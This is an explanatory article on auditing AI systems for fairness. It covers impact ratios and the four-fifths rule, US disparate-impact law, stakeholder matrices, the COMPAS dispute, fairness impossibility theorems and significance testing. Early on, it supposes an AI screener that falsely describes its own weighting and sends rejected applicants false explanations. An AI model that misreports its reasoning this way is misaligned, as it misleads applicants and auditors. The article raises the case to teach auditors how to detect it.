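# Fairness audits of AI systems: measuring outcomes, stated value trade-offs and stakeholders' judgements

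## What a fairness audit measures

A fairness audit (or bias audit) is a structured examination of whether an AI system treats people or groups fairly by a stated criterion. Employers, lenders and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a benefit, and an audit is one of the few ways for anyone outside the decision to check the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against a predetermined set of criteria. Setting the criteria in advance matters because an auditor who looks at the figures first can often find a criterion that the system passes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a related worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose whichever data or model gives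 the more flattering result.

### Three claims about one hiring system

Suppose a company advertises a job and receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. An AI system reads each applicant's CV and score on a short skills test, then recommends whom to interview. The recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations. The company says its system is fair, and the auditor has to work out what that means before measuring anything.

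Calling an AI system fair could mean that its decisions meet a fairness criterion, such as men and women advancing at similar rates. The auditor can check this against the record of decisions.

It could also mean that the company knows the system's values, because the system can describe them. Any screener makes value trade-offs, giving up some of one valued thing to gain more of another. This one might accept a lower test score from an applicant with longer experience. If the system includes a language model, the company can ask it how many years of experience make up for ten missing points on the test. The model will produce an answer, but that answer may be wrong. The auditor therefore has to compare the system's stated weights (the importance its answers assign to each consideration) with its revealed weights, which the auditor estimates from the system's choices.

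Or the company could mean that the system's stakeholders regard it as fair. These are the applicants, the recruiters who rely on it, the developers who built it and the wider public. To find out what they think, somebody has to ask them.

None of these claims follows from the others. For example, one version of the system might recommend 50 men and 49 women, easily meeting a similar-rates criterion. When asked to state its priorities, it ranks the skills test first, but in its actual choices no test score can make up for a year out of work. The group figures don't reveal this false account because as many men as women in this pool have spent a year out of work. Rejected applicants get a two-line email that gives no reason, and most of them think the process is unfair.

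The system can describe its weighting accurately and still do badly on outcomes and stakeholders' judgements. Suppose it gives heavy weight to long experience and correctly reports how many test points each year is worth. The women in the pool have fewer years in the trade on average, so only 30 of them advance, compared with 50 men. Applicants who learn of the weighting resent it because they believe a newcomer could pick up the job in a month.

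People can also approve of a system that fails on both other counts. In the example of the 50 men and 30 women, the system could send every rejected applicant a prompt, courteous and specific explanation that is false. An applicant sees only her own decision, so she cannot work out a selection rate from it, and she may well call the process fair if the explanation sounds reasonable. These cases are invented, and how often real systems resemble them is an empirical question, but they show that one kind of evidence cannot substitute for another.

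### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most audits of hiring systems begin with the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. The impact ratio then compares groups:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Gerchick and colleagues give a worked example that fits the company's case. In it, 50 of 100 men advance, a selection rate of 0.50, and 40 of 100 women advance, a rate of 0.40. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, and the men's is 1 because the men's rate is the denominator.

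The figure of 0.80 has a special status in the United States because of the four-fifths rule. The rule appears in the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines together in 1978 because two different sets existed and they wanted a single federal position. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above four-fifths (EEOC, 2024). Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the cause or intent.

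The ratio for the company's women is therefore exactly 0.8. The regulation covers ratios less than and greater than the threshold, but not ratios equal to it. Gerchick and colleagues count a violation only below 0.8. Had the system recommended 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the company would have had to explain a sign of adverse impact. One recommendation in 200 can change the result, which is a good reason to treat the threshold as a prompt to investigate further.

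The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap between the groups' rates. If 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.80 and the gap is 1 percentage point. If 95 of the men and 76 of the women advance, the ratio is still 0.80, but the gap is 19 percentage points.

The rule is rough, so the guidelines include exceptions to it. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If four men and four women apply and two men and one woman advance, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, but one more woman advancing would raise it to 1. The comparison is also less informative when a special recruiting drive makes a group's applicants unlike its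 usual ones.

An audit also has to specify which decision it measures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies look first at the whole hiring process. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, the AI system lets through 50 men and 30 women, and recruiters then hire five of each. Men and women have the same overall selection rate, 5 in 100, so the agencies would usually take no action over the AI stage, despite its selection-rate ratio of 0.6. An auditor assessing the AI system would still examine that stage. But Gerchick and colleagues point out that hiring often involves several interconnected tools and human decisions, so an audit of one tool in isolation is incomplete.

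The EEOC describes the four-fifths rule as "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no threshold for them. The legal test of discrimination comes instead from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the test's three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes disparate impact, the usual legal term for adverse impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

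None of those steps specifies a number. A practice with a ratio of 0.6 can be lawful if the employer justifies it, and one with a ratio of 0.9 can still lead to liability. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, discusses how these requirements may apply when the selection tool uses AI.

### Adverse impact and different treatment

A low impact ratio shows that a group fares worse, but not that the system treats anyone differently because of their group. The company's system would be applying different treatment if it marked down an application because it had a woman's name on it. If it marked down every applicant with a gap in employment, and more women than men had gaps, women would suffer an adverse impact under a rule that applies to everyone.

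The US Supreme Court allowed legal claims over the second kind of case in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer required a high school diploma or a pass on a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it.

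A system can also produce equal outcomes for men and women while treating individuals differently because of their sex. Suppose the company's system rejects ten women because they are women and recommends ten others for the same reason, which balances the totals. The impact ratio is 1, even though sex decided the outcome for twenty people. Comparing group totals cannot detect this. The auditor has to change the marker of group membership, keep everything else in the application the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. This test shows only what the system does. As Cen and Alur note, an audit that relies only on querying a system cannot reveal its developers' intentions.

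In American law the two ideas are now in conflict. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If unequal results alone expose employers to lawsuits, employers will protect themselves by monitoring the racial make-up of their results and adjusting it, which is different treatment by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office would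 keep disparate impact only to detect practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The worry about incentives is fair, and it applies to AI developers too, because the quickest way to repair a poor impact ratio is to give one group extra points. But intent is hard to look for in a machine-learning system. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A system can learn from past hiring to favour unbroken careers without anyone intending it. On the Office's reading, a practice escapes liability if it has some plausible connection to the job, so an employer using such a system would probably not be liable.

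The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Title VII and its three steps will stay in force for private plaintiffs and state agencies whether or not that happens. An auditor does the same arithmetic under either view of the law, and the Office itself accepts statistics as one piece of evidence from which to infer intentional discrimination.

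### Four dimensions of perceived fairness

Group rates and name changes concern what the system does, whereas perceived fairness is how fair people judge a decision, procedure or system to be. Workplace researchers have studied the components of perceived fairness for decades, in a field known as organisational justice. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020) applies that research to automated decisions, using four dimensions of perceived fairness.

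Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. An applicant who scored 85 on the skills test and was rejected, while a man who scored 70 was invited to interview, has a distributive complaint. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made: whether the same rules applied to everybody, whether the information was accurate, and whether mistakes could be challenged. An applicant can accept the rejection and still object that the system misread her CV and that she had nobody to tell. The remaining two dimensions, which researchers sometimes group as interactional fairness, concern how the company treated her during the process. Informational fairness concerns whether she got an honest and adequate explanation, and interpersonal fairness concerns whether the company treated her with courtesy and respect.

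The impact ratio covers only part of the distributive dimension, since people disagree about what a just distribution of interviews would be. Some want the best-qualified applicants to get them, and others care more about an even spread. A company could raise its ratio from 0.8 to 1 without improving any of the explanations it gives applicants. It could also improve the explanations without changing the ratio, which is more tempting because rewriting the rejection email takes little work.

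Lazo divided the four dimensions into 36 more specific norms and tested them in a prototype design tool. Twelve participants used it to design and audit a hypothetical loan system. Twelve people assessing a design tool can tell us little about how loan applicants feel, but Lazo also asked them whether they would consider an automatic decision by the system fair even if it went against them. This question was well chosen because it partly separates their judgement of the system from their pleasure or disappointment at the result.

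### Construct validity

Any of these measurements can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A measurement has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and the 1978 guidelines apply it to job selection. In the EEOC's definition, a construct validity study should show that a procedure measures how far candidates have identifiable characteristics that matter for success in the job. The guidelines also recognise criterion-related studies, which show that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance, and content studies, which show that the test is a representative sample of the work.

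If the company's system outputs a "suitability score" and learnt from the CVs of people the company hired before, the score may mostly measure resemblance to those people. Burrows asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Answering that properly takes work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 25 essential documentation requirements for a construct validity study under the guidelines, and regards the validation scheme as far more than the statute requires of employers. It may be right about the burden, but a lighter legal duty would not help the company find out what its score measures.

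The audit's own figures may also not measure what they appear to measure. An impact ratio of 0.8 may reflect the system's behaviour or an advertisement that attracted unusually experienced men. If a language model's output states that experience gets twice the weight of the test, this may match how the model decides, or it may only show that the model can produce a plausible explanation. If 70% of applicants in a survey call the process fair, that figure may reflect how many of them got an interview.

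An auditor can test a measure before relying on it. To check an outcome test, the auditor can build a simple screener with a known fault, such as a fixed penalty for women's names, and see whether the test detects it. The auditor can also ask a system to state weights that the auditor set by hand, and compare its answer with the real ones. For the survey, the auditor can compare applicants who had the same outcome but received different explanations. If their answers to a question about the explanation do not differ at all, the question is probably measuring something else.

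## Choosing the fairness criterion

An auditor has to decide which kind of unfairness to look for before measuring anything. A woman with a gap in her career, a recruiter who wants strong candidates and an employer worried about lawsuits might each choose a different test, and the same system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### The ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a table with stakeholders in its rows and their concerns in its columns. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, begins an audit with one. Her statement to a US Senate forum, *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), sets out three steps. First, the auditor defines the use case, meaning who uses the system, on whom and for which decisions. Next, the auditor asks each group of stakeholders how the system could fail or help them. Finally, the auditor measures those concerns and decides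 which are most urgent.

For a hiring system, O'Neil's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives older applicants, veterans and people with disabilities their own rows because their worries differ. The concerns can also include hopes. For example, an older applicant may expect a better chance if the software ignores age.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends judging each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people would suffer it and how badly. Red marks a grave harm or the breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow marks a lesser worry, and green marks none. In the article's example, a payments company's software blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customers' accounts. A false alarm is a serious problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company, which loses business. A missed fraud harms the company, while honest customers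 are indifferent, so a single count of errors would not show who is harmed.

The auditor turns the most serious concerns into tests. In the hiring company's matrix, a red cell might record the concern that capable women lose interviews because they took time out of work. The auditor would decide how large a difference calls for action, then compare how often the system rejects capable women and capable men. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a committee, pairs the tests with remediation steps. Some red cells can be tested without group statistics. If applicants fear that nobody will correct a misread CV, the auditor can submit a few corrections and check whether they are made.

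O'Neil accepts that the judgements in the cells are subjective and that other participants would make different ones. The company could also leave out a group whose complaints it wants to avoid, so the auditor should publish a list of who took part. A related tool, the relevancy matrix, separates measuring a metric from judging its importance. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it, the auditor scores each metric without regard to anyone's interests, then uses the matrix to connect the scores with the interests at stake.

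### Group and individual criteria

Equal selection rates, or statistical parity, is the criterion behind the impact ratio. It helps groups that employers have long excluded, and an auditor can check it from the decisions alone, without knowing who would have done the job well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. An employer can also meet it without treating people well, for example by interviewing the 40 best men and 40 women drawn at random.

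Other group criteria compare predictions with actual outcomes. A positive prediction is a prediction that the outcome in question will occur, whether that outcome is good (an applicant does the job well) or bad (a borrower defaults). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who wrongly receive a positive prediction. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who wrongly receive a negative prediction. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

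Equal error rates means that each group has the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate. This criterion serves the people who suffer from mistakes, such as capable applicants whom the system rejects or reliable borrowers whom it flags as likely defaulters. The argument for it is that two people who would behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. But a group's error rates also depend on who applies. If a lender's system wrongly flags 150 of a group's 500 reliable borrowers, the FPR is 0.30. If 500 very wealthy and equally reliable people from the same group then apply, and the system flags none of them, the FPR falls to 0.15, even though the same 150 people are still wrongly flagged.

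Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, means each group has the same positive predictive value (PPV). It is useful to decision-makers, who see the predictions long before the outcomes. A recruiter, for example, can trust a recommendation equally whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

Calibration applies this idea to every score instead of to a single yes-or-no prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) requires each score to match the outcome rate in every group, so 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group must have the outcome. Chouldechova's definition is looser, since the share must be the same in each group but need not match the score. Without calibration, 80% of men and 60% of women who score 0.7 might have the outcome, which would give a recruiter a reason to interpret the same score differently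 by sex. But a score can be perfectly calibrated without assessing anyone individually, as when a lender gives every applicant the average default rate of their group. Applying a cutoff to a calibrated score can also produce unequal predictive values, because the people above the cutoff may have much higher scores in one group than in another.

Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. It suits individual applicants, who care more about their own treatment than about group averages, and it can expose wrongs that cancel out in group totals. Deciding what makes two people similar is difficult because the relevant traits depend on the job. Degrees and publications may matter for an academic job, and strength and agility for logging.

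Deciding which factors are legitimate is harder in lending. US mortgage lenders treat FICO credit scores as a legitimate measure of creditworthiness, but mortgage payments have long counted towards those scores, while rent payments began to count only in 2014 and only in some versions. This favours homeowners over renters who pay just as reliably, and decades of racist lending practices helped determine who owns a home. Calculation cannot settle which factors are legitimate, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East treats as a question of ethics and policy.

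### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these criteria became a public argument in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program used by courts, of racial bias. COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as higher risk.

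In ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the test was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's data give some support to this, since 63% of higher-risk Black defendants and 59% of higher-risk white defendants reoffended. Other researchers also found that the scores were well calibrated.

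ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the tool from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looks different to a defendant it wrongly classes as a future criminal. The percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so once in its reply, reporting that the tool misclassified 45% of higher-risk Black defendants. The correct figure is 37% (805 of 2,174), compared with 41% of higher-risk white defendants (349 of 854). Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had been classed as higher-risk.

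Chouldechova calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences. If a court gives everyone above the cutoff the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, then among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups' sentences is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. With a minimum of no prison time and a maximum of 12 months, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

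### Why the criteria conflict

Arithmetic connects Northpointe's equal predictive values to ProPublica's unequal error rates. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who truly have the outcome.

1. The system catches all but the FNR share of the pN people with the outcome, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct positive predictions.
2. For every correct positive prediction, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.7, for example, 7 correct predictions come with 3 false ones.
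3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

The result is Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a lender's system flags likely defaulters in two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

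| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.075 |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The lender could equalise the error rates by wrongly flagging another 180 reliable borrowers in group B. This would help nobody in group A, and the PPV in group B would fall to 140/380, or about 0.37.

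The COMPAS figures follow the same pattern. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the identity implies that the FPR for white defendants would have been 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the white level, while holding PPV at 59% for both groups, would have required the tool to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova therefore suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

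Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration and two balance conditions. The balance conditions require the average score to be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

Calibration and balance can both hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. Let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome and *b* the average score of people without it. Balance makes *a* and *b* the same in both groups. If p is the share of a group with the outcome, the group's average score is p*a* + (1 − p)*b*, and calibration requires that average to equal p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = *b*/(1 − *a*), unless *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which is perfect prediction. The right-hand side is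 the same for both groups, so p must be the same too.

The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's. Even equal base rates guarantee little, because the obvious way to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score.

### How much the theorems rule out

The impossibility theorems apply when fairness criteria must hold exactly, which few practitioners need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that slightly relaxing the requirements leaves a large set of models that satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which the trade-off was often smaller in practice than the theorems suggest. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that more accurate models have more room to satisfy the criteria together, which makes sense because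 perfect prediction removes the conflict.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a usable bound on how close. The difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error in either group cannot exceed the calibration gap between the groups plus a weighted average of the two balance gaps. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and an average error of 0.4, the product is 0.12. If the score is calibrated, at least one balance gap must therefore be 0.12 or more.

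Whether a difference in positive predictive value (PPV) is tolerable depends on the decision. If Black defendants in Broward County had the same error rates as white defendants, the identity implies that their PPV would be 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Some courts might accept this 11-point difference in exchange for equal error rates, but others would worry that judges would learn to take a high score more seriously when the defendant was Black.

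The base rates may be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. Predictive value is calculated across both groups, so it changes more. Combining the corrected base rate with ProPublica's overall error rates lowers positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%.

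Even after correction, the data still record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and the error rates are misleading too.

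Choosing the wrong outcome to predict can do even more damage. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, which predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the scores predicted costs equally well for both groups could have missed this.

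*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions whether base rates are fixed. People may respond to a decision rule, for instance by training for a job once they expect a fair chance of getting it. In the paper's model, a designer can then find a rule with equal error rates and equal predictive value, even for groups that face very different costs. This result is more useful for designing a system than for auditing past decisions, whose base rates are already fixed.

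Another reply is that the criteria are not equally important, so losing one may not matter much. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial for a risk tool, but add that it may still be important to know about a failure of balance. They decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Their caution seems right, because which criterion matters most depends on how the score is used. A court that jails people based on a prediction has a strong reason to care about false positives. If a charity uses the same score to offer job training, a missed case is the more serious error. Where nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, equal selection rates may be the only criterion an auditor can check.

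Two criteria can sometimes apply at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* and *An Accounting Identity* both describe a method by Reich and Vijaykumar that calibrates the scores and then equalises the error rates of the decisions based on them. Scores that allow this exist only under certain conditions, and the predictive values of the decisions can still differ between groups.

### Weighting several criteria

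If no criterion clearly takes priority, stakeholders can give each one a weight. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, use eight measures, each a ratio in the style of the four-fifths rule, with values closer to 1 meaning greater parity. The measures differ in three ways: whether they compare individuals or groups, whether they accept existing differences between groups as legitimate, and whether they cover everyone or only people who truly have the outcome. Training the system then means minimising

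prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

where each R is a fairness ratio, each w is its weight, and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data with two imagined parties. Public safety advocates wanted Black and white reoffenders with similar numbers of previous offences to receive similar predictions. Civil rights organisations wanted similar average predictions for each racial group, whatever the base rates. With λ fixed at 3, changing the weights had these effects:

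| Weight on individual / group measure | Individual ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

The table gives the two parties specific figures to negotiate over. Moving from the top row to the bottom one lowers the individual ratio by 0.08 and raises the group ratio by 0.05. However, the accuracy figures are hard to believe, because COMPAS itself was right about 65% of the time on the same 7,214 defendants. A column in the training data probably revealed the outcome. The parties' preferences are also hypothetical, since Rahman and colleagues inferred them from published work and did not ask any advocates.

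A better experiment would fix both problems, but it would not settle how to weight the criteria. The data can show how much group parity the system gains for each point of individual fairness it gives up, but not whether that trade-off is worth making. A survey could show which criteria lay people prefer, but someone would still have to decide whose answers count and whether a majority may outvote the people harmed by the system's errors. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, argue that people with different standpoints need to negotiate such conflicts, and that technical staff should not settle them alone.

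Some of the judgements are made before the weights are set. In the COMPAS experiment, two defendants counted as similar if they had similar numbers of previous offences. A civil rights organisation might reject that measure because the number partly reflects how heavily the police patrolled a neighbourhood, and changing the weight on the resulting ratio would not answer the objection.

The auditor should record who chose the criteria and weights, whether they did so before seeing the results, what reasons they gave and who disagreed. The record should also include the results under other plausible weights. If the hiring company's system looks fair only when individual fairness has a weight of 0.9, applicants and regulators should be able to find that out.

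## Measuring group differences in decision records

An auditor who has chosen equal selection rates as the criterion can usually start with the system's records of past decisions. Calculating the rates is quick, but choosing which decisions to count takes longer, and the same records can show no gap or a large one depending on that choice.

### Decision stage and unit of analysis

Few screening tools output a plain yes or no. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains that pymetrics, which screens job applicants using online games, typically sorts them into three tiers. Applicants below the 50th percentile of scores are "Not Recommended", those from the 50th to the 70th are "Recommended", and those above are "Highly Recommended". A group's selection rate can be close to other groups' with a cutoff at the 50th percentile but much lower than theirs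 with one at the 70th. The auditor therefore has to find out which cutoff the employer uses and calculate the impact ratio there, or at each cutoff if recruiters use different ones.

The auditor also has to choose the unit of analysis, meaning the set of decisions that go into one ratio. It could be a single position, everything one employer decided, or everything a vendor's software decided for all its clients. Suppose, extending an illustration in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), that one vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

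| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.6 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled impact ratio is 1, yet a Black applicant for the finance job has half the chance that a White applicant has. The high rate for Black applicants at the warehouse doesn't help someone who wants to work in finance. White applicants for the warehouse job also have grounds for complaint, since their impact ratio is 50/80, or 0.63.

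Pooling records across jobs can create a gap as well as hide one. For example, a tool might recommend 80% of applicants for an easy job and 20% for a competitive one, whatever their race. If 20 Black applicants apply for the easy job and 80 for the competitive one, 32 of the 100 get a recommendation. If 80 White applicants apply for the easy job and 20 for the competitive one, 68 of the 100 do. The pooled ratio of Black to White selection rates is 0.47, although the two groups have equal selection rates within each job.

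The single position is normally the right unit for hiring, and US guidelines use it. Some positions attract too few applicants for a reliable result. In those cases, according to the guidelines quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), the evidence may include results from a longer period, or from the same procedure used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere. For example, an auditor with twelve applicants for a finance job could add last year's applicants for that job, but not applicants for warehouse jobs.

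### Significance tests

Even if a tool has no tendency to favour either group, their selection rates will rarely match exactly. The usual check on whether chance could explain a gap is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group selected most often, s₂ is the rate of the group being examined, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

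In the finance job, 90 of 200 applicants get a recommendation, so p̂ is 0.45 and the denominator is √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02), or about 0.07. The gap of 0.30 gives a z of about 4.3, so chance is a very poor explanation.

If the hiring system described earlier recommends 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.78, but z is only 1.6, which is not significant. With the same rates and about 160 applicants of each sex, the result would be significant. The auditor therefore shouldn't report the result from the smaller sample as evidence that the system is fair, because the sample may be too small to detect a real gap.

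In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a system recommends 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8, but the impact ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the gap serious. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

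Testing many positions adds false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 positions in which two groups have the same underlying rates, about five will reach 1.96 by luck. With more than two groups the number can be higher, because the comparison is always with whichever group came out on top. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged positions that are false alarms. To hold it at 5%, the auditor:

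1. converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the underlying rates were equal
2. ranks the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest
3. gives the position at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of positions tested)
4. finds the last position in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that position and every one ranked above it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten positions for group differences and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.040, plus four above 0.2. Six are below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with the false discovery rate set at 5%, compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 0.005 and raises the limit by 0.005 for each p-value after that. The fourth p-value is the last to fall within its limit (0.019 against 0.020), so the auditor flags four positions instead of six.

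An auditor who searches hundreds of positions for the worst ones needs to correct for multiple testing, but one who agreed beforehand to examine a single job does not, because that is only one test. Bommasani and colleagues add that uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcing the law, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. A report on many positions should give the counts with and without the correction.

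### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues applied these methods to pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Their study is the largest of hiring algorithms in actual use.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The study treated scores above 0.5 as recommendations, and on average 58% of applications scored that high. Employers probably reject most of the others without reading them, since the average position attracts 2,404 applications.

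The results for the four largest racial groups were:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, corrected | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact against it (corrected) | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

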